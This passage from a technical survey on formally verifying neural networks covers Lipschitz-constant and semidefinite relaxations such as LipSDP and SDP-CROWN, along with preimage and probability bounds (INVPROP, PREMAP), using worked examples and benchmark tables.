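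Splitting the input set is more useful. The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on any piece whose image stays a convex polytope after every layer. In Example A, this requires splitting the input set into the three linear pieces. Example B needs no split because the ReLU outputs fill a convex set, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Splitting Example B until every neuron is stable would produce four cases. For the maximum of d inputs, splitting this way would produce 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases instead of one.

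Verifiers save less in practice than these counts suggest. The comparison assumes that a single-neuron method keeps splitting until every neuron is stable, but a verifier can stop as soon as its bound proves the property. The strongest joint relaxation also takes far more computation per case on a large network. Nobody has a fast general way to find the convex pieces. Mao and colleagues point to earlier work in which applying multi-neuron relaxations before branch-and-bound improved overall performance.

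The barrier theorems show that every fixed relaxation fails on some network, often one built for the proof. They don't establish how large the error is on a particular trained network, or whether training could keep it small. Salman and colleagues' results suggest that training can, since the triangle program was nearly exact on a network trained with a related bound. Mao and colleagues propose training with multi-neuron relaxations for the same reason, but leave open how to do it efficiently and whether the resulting networks would be more accurate.

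## Semidefinite relaxations and Lipschitz constants

Relaxing each neuron separately loses the most precision when the allowed changes form a Euclidean ball. In a ball, a large change to one coordinate leaves less room for changes to the others, and a box ignores this trade-off. The box's corners are farther from the center than the ball's surface by the factor of √n described earlier, which is about 181 for a layer of 32,768 neurons.

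Example B shows the effect in two dimensions. If the inputs lie in the unit disc, x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, the exact range of g is still [0, 2]. The dual-norm formula gives exact preactivation bounds of [−√2, √2] for both neurons. But the two chords over these intervals add up to x₁ + √2, so the upper bound is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

Lipschitz constants and semidefinite relaxations both work with Euclidean distance directly. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the network's output can change with its input, and a semidefinite relaxation represents products of the network's values. SDP-CROWN, a 2025 verifier, uses both ideas inside a backward pass.

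### A radius from a margin and a constant

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. If a margin has constant L and equals m at the image x₀, it stays positive at every distance below m/L. A margin of 1.5 and a constant of 3 therefore certify a radius of 0.5. If L is the constant of the whole vector of scores, the radius is m/(√2·L), because subtracting one score from another can increase the change by a factor of √2. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) prove this version in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. A program computes the constant once, and certifying each new image then takes only an ordinary forward pass.

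The simplest Lipschitz constant is the product of the layers' spectral norms. It is valid because the spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and ReLU never increases distances. In Example A, the product is √5 · √2 ≈ 3.16. Adding up the absolute products of the weights along each path gives a slightly better constant, 2 + 1 = 3. Since f(0) = 1 and every input is within 1 of 0, a constant of 3 implies that f lies in [−2, 4]. The true constant is 2, the steepest slope of f, which gives [−1, 3].

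Even the true Lipschitz constant gives a wider range here than a zonotope does, because it allows the steepest slope everywhere and in both directions. The layer norms work better in Example B. Both are √2, so their product gives a constant of 2, and the resulting upper bound on the unit disc is exact. The lower bound is −2.

### Bounding the slope locally

A Lipschitz constant that only has to hold on the input set can be smaller than a global one. For a network with one hidden layer, the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's partial derivatives, is W₂SW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For an unstable neuron, which can be on or off depending on the input, the relaxation allows any value in [0, 1]. Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues introduced together with Fast-Lin, bounds the Jacobian's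 entries with intervals. RecurJac later tightened these bounds by computing them recursively from layer to layer.

In Example A the slope is 2s₁ − s₂ with s₁ and s₂ in [0, 1], so it lies in [−1, 2] and the Lipschitz constant is 2. For x in [−0.25, 0.25] both neurons are always on, so the slope is 1 and the resulting range, [0.75, 1.25], is exact.

With more layers, the intervals suffer from the dependency problem. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) uses zonotopes instead. A forward pass finds the possible slopes of every activation. A backward pass then works like backpropagation, but with a zonotope of possible gradients instead of one vector. The method also handles networks with many outputs, such as image generators for MNIST and CIFAR-10. It gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, since computing the exact constant of a ReLU network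 is NP-hard.

### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues' method, LipSDP, takes account of how the layers combine, and its constant holds for all inputs. It uses the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. If a neuron's preactivation changes by Δz and its output by Δy, then

Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0.

Take two inputs of Example A that differ by 1, and let a and b be the changes in the two ReLU outputs. The preactivations change by 2 and −1, so a(2 − a) and b(−1 − b) are both non-negative. Adding them with the multipliers 2 and 4 gives

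(a + b)² ≤ (a + b)² + 2a(2 − a) + 4b(−1 − b) = 4 − (a − b − 2)² − 2b² ≤ 4.

The output therefore changes by at most 2. The same inequality scales to any other distance between the inputs, so it proves the exact Lipschitz constant.

LipSDP searches for the multipliers that give the smallest constant. The multipliers must make a certain matrix M positive semidefinite, which means that v·Mv ≥ 0 for every vector v. This search is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with a linear objective and constraints of this kind.

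LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as in the calculation above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but looser. A third variant, LipSDP-Network, adds constraints on pairs of neurons, but these do not always hold. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −2 to −1, so its output stays at 0, while another's input and output both rise from 1 to 1.5. The difference between the input changes is 0.5 and the difference between the output changes is −0.5. This violates the pairwise constraint, which requires the second difference to lie between 0 and the first. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) cites a published counterexample and builds only on the other two variants.

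On networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues split deep networks into short blocks and multiply the blocks' Lipschitz constants, which loses some precision. With blocks of five layers, a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each took about 12 minutes.

Later methods speed up the computation. LipSDP's matrix links only neighbouring layers, and *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this to replace one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. Xu and Sivaranjani also split the constraint into an equivalent set, with one constraint per layer. Their algorithm ECLipsE chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, using only the next layer's weights, so the result may be looser than LipSDP's. ECLipsE-Fast uses a single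 multiplier per layer and calculates it with a formula. The two algorithms are up to several thousand times faster than earlier methods.

The table compares the constants for Example A.

| Method | Constant | Range of f |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 3.16 | [−2.16, 4.16] |
| Absolute path weights | 3 | [−2, 4] |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.35 | [−1.35, 3.35] |
| LipSDP-Layer | 2.08 | [−1.08, 3.08] |
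| LipSDP-Neuron, ECLipsE, Jacobian intervals | 2 | [−1, 3] |

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses Lipschitz constants to prove the stability of systems containing neural networks. It reports that on larger networks, ECLipsE is usually nearly as tight as LipSDP and ECLipsE-Fast is looser. It also describes EP-LipSDP, which turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem without loosening the optimal bound. But *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that LipSDP methods generally still scale much worse than multiplying layer norms.

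### ReLU as quadratic constraints

A semidefinite program can also bound a margin directly on a given input set. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from the fact that y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities select the larger. An input interval [l, u] also has a quadratic form, x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. The relaxation then takes three steps:

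1. Put the number 1, the inputs and the ReLU outputs into one vector v, and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries.
2. Replace each square or product in the constraints with the matching entry of P. All the constraints are now linear in P.
3. A matrix P has the form vvᵀ exactly when it is positive semidefinite and has rank one. The rank condition makes the problem non-convex, so drop it.

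The remaining problem is a semidefinite program, and its optimal value is a valid bound for the same reason as the triangle program's.

Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between some vectors. Dropping the rank condition therefore amounts to replacing each number in the network with a vector. Let e be the unit vector that stands for the number 1, so that the value of a quantity is its vector's dot product with e. The ReLU equation becomes Y·(Y − Z) = 0, which places Y on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to Z. It follows that

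Y·e ≤ (Z·e + ‖Z‖)/2.

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate their relaxation with the network of Example B. Its preactivations are X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂, so adding the two inequalities gives an upper bound of

X₁·e + (‖X₁ + X₂‖ + ‖X₁ − X₂‖)/2.

On the original box, X₁ and X₂ have length at most 1. By the parallelogram law, the squares of the two lengths in the bracket add up to at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2. The upper bound is therefore 1 + √2, or about 2.41, compared with 3 from the triangle relaxation. On the unit disc, the squares add up to at most 2 and the bound is exactly 2.

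For a single neuron, the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite relaxation. If the pre-activation z lies in [−1, 3], then at z = 0 the triangle allows outputs up to 0.75, while the semidefinite relaxation allows outputs up to 0.87. A semidefinite program can include both sets of constraints.

The semidefinite relaxation has a larger advantage over the linear program when there are several neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for networks with random weights, the gap between the two grows with the square root of the dimension. They also obtained the first non-trivial certificates at ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm for a moderately large, adversarially trained MNIST network. Tjeng and Tedrake concurrently obtained such certificates with an exact solver.

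### Solving the program with forward and backward passes

Standard interior-point solvers need time of order n⁶ and memory of order n⁴ for n neurons, so 1,000 neurons require storing on the order of a trillion numbers.

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, reduced the memory to order n by working with multipliers. They rescale every value in the network to [−1, 1] and give each constraint a multiplier. The quantity to bound then becomes a constant plus ½ vᵀMv, where the matrix M depends on the multipliers. Suppose we find non-negative numbers κᵢ such that diag(κ) − M is positive semidefinite. Since no vᵢ² exceeds 1,

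vᵀMv ≤ Σκᵢvᵢ² ≤ Σκᵢ.

If the matrix isn't positive semidefinite, adding the absolute value of its most negative eigenvalue to every κᵢ makes it positive semidefinite. Every choice of multipliers therefore gives a valid bound, as with the dual of the triangle program. The solver estimates the eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, which takes only forward and backward passes through the network. The final proof needs a guaranteed lower bound on the eigenvalue, because an iterative estimate may be above the true value.

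They applied the solver to convolutional networks trained adversarially but not for verification. On MNIST at ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, verified accuracy rose from 1% with linear programming relaxations to 88%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it rose from 6% to 40%. Semidefinite relaxations can therefore be far tighter than linear ones on boxes too. However, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) judge in *SDP-CROWN* that, even with such solvers, semidefinite relaxations take too much computation for networks with more than 10,000 neurons.

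### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN keeps α-CROWN's backward pass and its slopes, and changes only the constant term of each linear bound. At a ReLU layer, the pass has to find a bound

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h.

Suppose first that the preactivations z lie in a ball of radius ρ around zero. Raising zᵢ from zero changes c·ReLU(z) − g·z by cᵢ − gᵢ per unit, and lowering it changes the expression by gᵢ per unit. The worst change per unit is therefore dᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0). In a box of half-width ρ, every neuron can move by the full ρ, so the constant has to be h = −ρΣ|dᵢ|. In the ball, it can be

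h = −ρ√(Σdᵢ²).

This is up to √n times closer to zero, and it is the best possible constant for the given slopes.

In Example B on the unit disc, the preactivations fill a disc of radius √2. To bound the sum of the ReLUs from above, the program bounds its negative from below, so both entries of c are −1. The chords have slope 0.5, so both entries of g and both entries of d are −0.5. The constant is −1 for the disc and −√2 for the box. Using the disc therefore lowers the upper function from x₁ + √2 to x₁ + 1, whose maximum on the unit disc is 2, the exact value.

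For a ball with centre ẑ, SDP-CROWN puts a single multiplier λ > 0 on the constraint ‖z − ẑ‖² ≤ ρ². The problem then separates into one small problem per neuron, and solving these gives

h = −½(λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + Σφᵢ²/λ), where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

Every positive λ gives a sound bound, so the program tunes λ and the slopes together by gradient steps. The method adds one parameter per layer, while a full semidefinite relaxation has about n².

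The next table gives upper bounds for Example B. For SDP-CROWN on the box, the program first encloses the box in a disc of radius √2.

| Method | Box | Unit disc |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle relaxation | 3 | 2.41 |
| Product of layer norms | 2.83 | 2 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41 | 2 |
| SDP-CROWN | 2.41 | 2 |
| Exact maximum | 2 | 2 |

In deeper layers, SDP-CROWN requires a new ball for each set of preactivations. It multiplies the previous radius by the layer's spectral norm to get the new one, so in a network with large norms the balls soon become too big to be useful. In the 2025 tests, Chiu and colleagues therefore retrained all nine networks to have a small Lipschitz constant. They trained a network normally, then trained a second one to imitate its outputs while penalising large spectral norms.

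On these networks, LipSDP was hardly better than multiplying layer norms. Both verified 39% of 200 images on a CIFAR-10 network called CNN-A, but LipSDP took 1.7 hours to compute its constant, while multiplying the norms took 0.2 seconds. SDP-CROWN verified 49% and took 12 seconds per image.

SDP-CROWN wasn't always the tightest method. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, it verified 32.5% of images, taking 2.5 seconds per image. GCP-CROWN, which combines branch-and-bound with cutting planes, verified 41% in 173 seconds per image. A full semidefinite relaxation reportedly verified 53% in 0.3 hours per image. The 53% is doubtful because attacks in 2026 on the same network at the same radius failed on only 50.5% of images. Either the two tests used different images or some of the proofs were wrong.

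### Keeping the affine image

Affine-image SDP-CROWN (2026) is meant for networks with large norms. An affine layer maps an ellipsoid of inputs to a tilted and stretched ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses this in an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which can be far too wide in directions where the true set is narrow. The new method also requires the preactivations z to satisfy z = Wx + b for some x in the previous ellipsoid. This describes the first layer's preactivations exactly, but in later layers any error in the previous set carries over.

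The extra constraint has multipliers λⱼ, and the bound is valid only if a number σ is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of

M = D Wᵀ diag(λ) W D,

where D is a diagonal matrix of the ellipsoid's half-widths. Enforcing this exactly would require a large semidefinite program at every step. Chiu and colleagues use a simpler sufficient condition, which requires for every row i that

σ ≥ Mᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|,

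with positive scaling factors lᵢ that the program tunes. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) has 5 as its largest eigenvalue. With equal factors the condition demands σ ≥ 6, but with l = (2, 1) it demands exactly 5. In a convolutional layer, most entries of M are zero, because two inputs interact only if they appear together in some convolution window. A graphics processor can exploit this.

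The new method also reduces functional loss by tuning the slopes g freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN's family, which is designed for boxes.

### Results on two kinds of network

The table gives verified accuracy and average time per image for two CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 tests. ConvLarge has 65,546 neurons and was trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, while CNN-A-Adv is smaller and was not. For layer norms, the time is for computing the Lipschitz constant once.

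| Method | ConvLarge, radius 8/255 | Time | CNN-A-Adv, radius 32/255 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 11.1 s | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| β-CROWN | 6% | 139.0 s | 12.5% | 122.2 s |
| Product of layer norms | 47.5% | 1.2 s | 0% | 0.4 s |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 38.5 s | 9% | 8.0 s |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN | 66.5% | 7.7 s | 39.5% | 24.6 s |
| The same with branch-and-bound | 70.5% | 14.3 s | 49% | 49.1 s |
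| Unbroken by attack | 72.5% | – | 63.5% | – |

On ConvLarge, multiplying a few norms beats α-CROWN and β-CROWN by more than 40 percentage points. The further gain from 63.5% to 66.5% probably comes from the freely tuned slopes. It doesn't come from affine images, because Chiu and colleagues used that constraint only in the first layer of the networks without Lipschitz training. On CNN-A-Adv, multiplying norms verifies no inputs, and SDP-CROWN does worse than β-CROWN. The new method more than quadruples SDP-CROWN's verified accuracy there, but even with branch-and-bound, its verified accuracy is 14.5 points below the accuracy under attack.

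### What training for a small constant changes

Four of the CIFAR-10 networks share one architecture but differ in their training, so comparing them shows the benefits and drawbacks of a small Lipschitz constant. The constants below are products of layer norms. The last column gives results for affine-image SDP-CROWN with branch-and-bound.

| Training | Accuracy | Constant | Radius | Unbroken by attack | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image with splitting |
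|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small constant (CNN-A) | 62% | 0.99 | 24/255 | 55.5% | 49% | 54% |
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 325 | 8/255 | 75.5% | 34.5% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial (CNN-A-Adv) | 70.5% | 632 | 32/255 | 63.5% | 9% | 49% |
| Adversarial (CNN-A-Adv4) | 60.5% | 446 | 32/255 | 53% | 14.5% | 42% |

The small Lipschitz constant makes verification much easier. On CNN-A, the proofs come within 1.5 points of the upper bound set by attacks, and layer norms alone verify 39% of images almost instantly. But CNN-A is less accurate than two of the other three networks. CNN-A-Adv is 8.5 points more accurate, and its verified accuracy at CNN-A's radius of 24/255 is at least 49%, because proofs at 32/255 also hold at smaller radii. The corresponding lower bound with SDP-CROWN was only 9%. Much of the apparent advantage of Lipschitz training therefore came from the verifier's weakness on other networks.

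On MNIST, adversarial training clearly does better than Lipschitz training. One convolutional architecture reaches 87.5% accuracy with a Lipschitz constant of 1.14 after Lipschitz training, and 98.5% with a constant of 514 after adversarial training. The new method with branch-and-bound verifies the adversarially trained network on 96.5% of images at radius 0.25. The Lipschitz-trained network can't match that at any radius, because it misclassifies 12.5% of the unchanged images. This may reflect the specific training method more than Lipschitz training in general, since the tests don't include architectures that other researchers have designed to have a constant of at most 1.

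## Bounding the inputs behind an output, and its probability

Verifiers usually bound the outputs that a given set of inputs can produce. Linear bounds can also help determine which inputs can produce a given output, and how likely that output is when the inputs are random.

### From outputs back to inputs

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that the network maps into it. In Example A, the preimage of "f(x) is at most 1" is [−0.5, 0]. Finding a preimage exactly generally requires going through the network's linear pieces, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

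An over-approximation contains the whole preimage, and here it comes from lower bounds on f. With a slope of 1 for both neurons, f(x) ≥ x + 1, so f(x) ≤ 1 requires x ≤ 0. With slopes of 0 and 1, f(x) ≥ 0.5 − x, so f(x) ≤ 1 also requires x ≥ −0.5. Each bound alone leaves a larger interval, but together they give [−0.5, 0], which is exactly the preimage.

An under-approximation contains only inputs that provably produce the output, so we compute it from upper bounds. The chords give f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 2, which is at most 1 only for x ≤ −2. No allowed input satisfies this, so the first under-approximation is empty. If we cut the input interval at −0.5 and 0 and recompute the chords, the upper bound on the middle piece is exactly 1, and the under-approximation is then exact too.

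Whether to use an over-approximation or an under-approximation depends on the purpose. An over-approximation of the states that lead to a collision includes every state a controller must avoid. An under-approximation of the images that a classifier labels correctly contains no misclassified images.

### Using the output constraint

A preimage search often starts from the network's whole input domain, where preactivation bounds are very loose, but the output constraint can tighten them. In Example A, the first neuron's bounds are [−1.5, 2.5] over all inputs but [−0.5, 0.5] over the inputs with f(x) ≤ 1. The second neuron's bounds shrink from [−0.5, 1.5] to [0.5, 1], which makes that neuron stable.

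INVPROP, which Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, does this with a multiplier γ ≥ 0. To bound the smallest x with f(x) ≤ 1, it minimises

x + γ(f(x) − 1).

The added term is zero or negative on the preimage, so the result is never above the true minimum. With γ = 1 and the lower bound 0.5 − x for f, the expression is at least −0.5 for every x, which proves that x ≥ −0.5. Replacing x with the first neuron's preactivation, 2x + 0.5, and setting γ = 2 proves that this preactivation is also at least −0.5. The program tunes γ and the slopes together by gradient ascent.

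In ordinary propagation, a layer's bounds depend only on earlier layers. With an output constraint, tighter bounds in a late layer can also tighten those in an early layer, so INVPROP goes through the layers repeatedly. In one control problem, these repeated passes shrank a hidden layer's intervals by two orders of magnitude and the volume of the over-approximation by four orders of magnitude. The time needed to refine every layer grows quadratically with depth.

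Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a small controller for an object moving along a line. They looked for the preimage, the set of states from which the object would enter an obstacle up to ten steps later. INVPROP returned a set 1.46 times as large as the preimage in 17.9 seconds. ReBreach-LP, an earlier method that solves linear programs, returned a set 4,021 times as large as the preimage in 42.9 seconds. For a quadrotor with six state variables, INVPROP's set had a volume of 0.000025 and took 214 seconds, while ReBreach-LP's had a volume of 0.064 and took 662 seconds. The volumes differ by a factor of about 2,600, although the paper's text gives 257.

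Each INVPROP run returns one convex set, which can fit poorly because a preimage need not be convex. Another test used a small classifier trained to flag unfamiliar inputs, and bounded the set of inputs it classifies as familiar. Mixed-integer programming produced a convex set 1.47 times as large as the preimage in 1,562 seconds. INVPROP's set was 4.39 times as large but took 4 seconds. With the input space split into four parts, INVPROP reduced the ratio to 1.14 in 12 seconds.

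The output constraint also helps prove robustness. Adversarial inputs are the preimage of "the margin is at most 0", so a verifier can assume this constraint while it tightens intermediate bounds. If it finds that no input satisfies the constraint, the network is robust. Adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN raised the number of proofs on four MNIST networks from 149 to 154 out of 200. On an object detector with 167,000 neurons, the number rose from 48 to 54 out of the 116 problems that α,β-CROWN could not prove immediately.

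### PREMAP

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, approximate a preimage by a union of polytopes that don't overlap. Their method takes four steps:

1. Write the output set as constraints gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 and bound each gᵢ by linear functions on the current region. The lower functions define a polytope inside the preimage, and the upper functions define one around it.
2. Tune the slopes to enlarge the inner polytope or shrink the outer one. The program estimates the volume from sampled points, using a smoothed count so that it has a gradient.
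3. Split the region where the polytope and the preimage differ most in estimated volume.
4. Repeat until the coverage (the volume of the polytopes divided by that of the preimage) reaches a target.

The program can split on inputs or on unstable neurons. For inputs, it tries halving each input's range and keeps the most promising split. For neurons, it chooses the one that divides the samples most evenly. It then adds multipliers for the split constraints, as β-CROWN does. Every inner polytope provably lies inside the preimage, because the samples only guide the search, but the reported coverage is estimated from samples.

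The table gives results for networks that choose a parking space, advise pilots, balance a pole, land a spacecraft and guide an aircraft back into formation. For the last three, it shows the largest input region tested.

| Task (hidden neurons) | Inner coverage | Time | Outer coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (20) | 94.5% | 1.1 s | 108.1% | 1.1 s |
| Collision avoidance (21) | 90.8% | 10.8 s | 104.1% | 1.0 s |
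| Pole balancing (2 × 64) | 75.5% | 30.6 s | 124.6% | 11.5 s |
| Moon landing (2 × 64) | 75.1% | 76.2 s | 124.9% | 72.3 s |
| Formation flying (2 × 256) | 75.0% | 589.9 s | 124.4% | 41.5 s |

PREMAP stops when it reaches its target, so the times are more informative than the coverage. The targets were 90% and 110% for the first two tasks and 75% and 125% for the others. An exact method took 3,175 seconds on average for parking and 6,363 for collision avoidance.

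In a separate comparison on the formation-flying network, PREMAP's inner approximation covered 76.5% of the preimage and took 13 seconds, while a newer version of INVPROP covered 44.1% in 361 seconds. For pole balancing, INVPROP's outer approximation was tighter, at 112% of the preimage's size against 124% for PREMAP, but it took 225 seconds instead of 6. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining INVPROP's intermediate bounds with PREMAP's choice of splits.

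PREMAP splits on neurons for MNIST because trying a split on each of an image's 784 pixels takes too much memory and time. On a network with six layers of 100 neurons, it covered 75% of the correctly classified part of a box with ε = 0.09 in 366 seconds. Without the split multipliers, it covered only 16.5% in 507 seconds. It covered less for patches, whose pixels may take any value, reaching 43% in 514 seconds for a 4 × 4 patch at the centre of the image.

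On the same network at ε = 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. PREMAP found two polytopes in 3 seconds that together contained every sampled point of the box. This doesn't prove robustness, because the polytopes may leave out a region too thin for the samples to hit, like the regions around the planted counterexamples in the first section.

PREMAP's successor, PREMAP2, also handles convolutional networks, which have many more unstable neurons. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) improves the choice of which neurons to split and uses each split to tighten bounds in other layers. PREMAP2 was at least ten times faster than PREMAP on control tasks, and it finished within the time limit three times as often on non-trivial patch problems.

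### Running hybrid zonotopes backwards

A hybrid zonotope, in which some noise terms can only be −1 or 1, can represent the set of input-output pairs of a ReLU network. For Example A, these are the pairs (x, f(x)), whose graph is three line segments. To find a preimage, the program keeps the pairs whose output is in the target set and takes their x coordinates. The same set of pairs can be reused for any target.

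*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends this to recurrent networks, which keep a hidden state from one time step to the next. Each update combines the previous hidden state with new values from the layer below. Both must come from the same starting point, so the method keeps the equations they share when it joins their sets. The result is exact, but every unstable ReLU adds one binary term, four continuous terms and three equations.

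To limit this growth, the method ranks all unstable neurons by the area of their triangle relaxation, −lu/2. It represents the top N exactly and uses the triangle for the others. In Example A, the preimage of the target f(x) ≥ 2 is [0.75, 1]. If both neurons use triangles, the outer set is [0, 1]. The first neuron's triangle has an area of 1.875 and the second's 0.375, so with N = 1 the first neuron becomes exact and the outer set shrinks to [0.6, 1]. With N = 2, the outer set equals the preimage.

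Their main test was a simulated system of two carts with springs and dampers. One recurrent network with four memory units modelled the carts, and another with eight controlled them. The researchers computed the starting states that bring the carts into a small unsafe region at the fifth time step, and the trajectories from those states. In the corresponding forward analysis, at most nine ReLUs were unstable. They report no running times, and checking whether a hybrid zonotope is empty requires mixed-integer programming, so the experiment gives little evidence about larger networks.

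Zhang and Xu generally prefer forward analysis for proving safety, because the starting set is usually much smaller than the whole state domain. If the proof fails, the backward set shows which starting states caused the failure.

### Bounding a probability

Suppose x is uniformly distributed over [−1, 1] in Example A. The preimage of f(x) ≤ 1 has length 0.5 out of 2, so its probability is 0.25. An over-approximation of the preimage gives an upper bound on the probability, and an under-approximation gives a lower bound. The bound f(x) ≥ x + 1 restricts x to [−1, 0], so the probability is at most 0.5. If we split the interval at 0, CROWN's slopes give the lower bounds 0.5 − x on the left half and x + 1 on the right. These restrict x to [−0.5, 0], so the upper bound on the probability falls to 0.25, the exact value.

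Zhang and colleagues use inner polytopes to check that a network chooses the right action on at least 90% of an input region. The check took 5.6 seconds for a collision-avoidance network, 12.1 seconds for pole balancing and 429 seconds for the moon lander. If the program estimates the polytopes' volumes by sampling, the result is also an estimate. A proof requires computing the volumes exactly or bounding them from below.

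In 2024, David Boetius and others used branch-and-bound to compute probabilities directly. Their method splits the input space and bounds the output on each part. The lower bound on the probability that a property holds is the total probability of the parts where every input provably satisfies it. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the parts where every input provably violates it. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the undecided parts. Björklund and colleagues note that splitting the input space scales poorly beyond low-dimensional data.

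PROVEN, which Lily Weng and others published in 2019, combines linear bounds with concentration inequalities, according to *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025). Concentration inequalities limit how often a sum of random terms strays far from its mean. For instance, suppose a linear lower bound on a margin equals 10 at the original image and has coefficients of 1 or −1 for 784 pixels. If every pixel changes by 0.1 in the worst direction, the bound falls to −68.4. But if the changes are independent, have mean zero and lie between −0.1 and 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a fall of 10 or more to

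exp(−2 × 10² / (784 × 0.2²)) ≈ 0.0017.

The margin is therefore positive with probability at least 99.8%. This guarantee depends on the assumed distribution. An attacker who chooses all the changes together doesn't satisfy the independence assumption.

Probabilistic star sets, which Hoang-Dung Tran and others introduced in 2023, are exact star sets whose variables have a Gaussian distribution. The program adds up the probabilities of the parts of these stars that satisfy the property. This also works with the uniform distribution in Example A, where the pieces [−1, −0.25] and [−0.25, 0.5] each contribute 0.125 and the third piece contributes nothing. To save time, the program can drop unlikely stars and add their total probability to the upper bound.

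In a Bayesian neural network, the weights are random. In 2020, Matthew Wicker and others proposed choosing boxes of weights and running interval propagation with intervals for both the weights and the inputs. If this proves that the output is safe for every weight setting in a box, the box's probability counts towards a lower bound on the probability that the network is safe. For example, replace the weight 2 in Example A with a normally distributed weight w with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. For w in [1.5, 2.5], interval propagation proves that the output is at most 4.5 for every x in [−1, 1]. The weight lies in this range with probability 95.4%, so the property holds with at least that probability. The true probability is almost 1, because the property holds for every w between −2.5 and 4.

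All these methods can give a sound bound on a probability, as long as the program correctly bounds the probability of each region or branch. Such a bound holds with certainty, even though the input or the weights are random.

### Bounds that hold with some probability

PT-LiRPA, the method of Marzari and colleagues, gives a different kind of guarantee. It runs the network on random inputs, uses the smallest and largest sampled values at each neuron as preactivation bounds, and then applies the usual linear relaxation. The sampled ranges are usually narrower than those from ordinary propagation, which tightens the final bounds. But a neuron's true value may lie outside its sampled range, in which case the final bound may be wrong.

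The number of samples determines the confidence level. If a fraction 1 − R of the inputs gives the lowest values at a neuron, n independent samples all miss that fraction with probability Rⁿ. For R = 0.999, 4,603 samples are enough to bring this probability below 1%. We can then be 99% confident that at most 0.1% of inputs give values below the sampled minimum.

This does not limit how far below the minimum those values lie. Suppose a neuron is on for only 0.01% of inputs. With 4,603 samples, there is a 63% chance that it is off in all of them, and the program would then treat it as always off. If later weights are large, ignoring this neuron could change the output a lot. Marzari and colleagues therefore also bound the size of the error, using extreme value theory, which studies the smallest and largest values in random samples. They conclude that the resulting bounds are sound with the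 chosen confidence.

Tests on MNIST and CIFAR networks compared PT-LiRPA with PROVEN and with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input. At 99% confidence or more, PT-LiRPA's certified radius was up to 3.31 times that of one of these methods and up to 2.26 times that of the other. It was up to 3.62 times the radius from worst-case verifiers. PT-LiRPA also answered some competition problems that those verifiers had failed to settle.

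PT-LiRPA's larger radii come with a weaker guarantee, so these gains don't make it a better worst-case verifier. Marzari and colleagues present it as a complement to formal methods for problems that are otherwise too hard. It is least suitable where a single rare failure matters, since sampling tends to miss rare inputs.

### Probabilistic abstract interpretation

Classical abstract interpretation requires each abstract element to cover all the values it stands for. Probabilistic abstract interpretation drops this requirement and approximates how a program transforms probability distributions. A linear map A compresses a distribution into a simpler description, and its Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse G maps the description back as closely as possible. The abstract version of a layer f is A′fG, where A′ compresses the layer's output.

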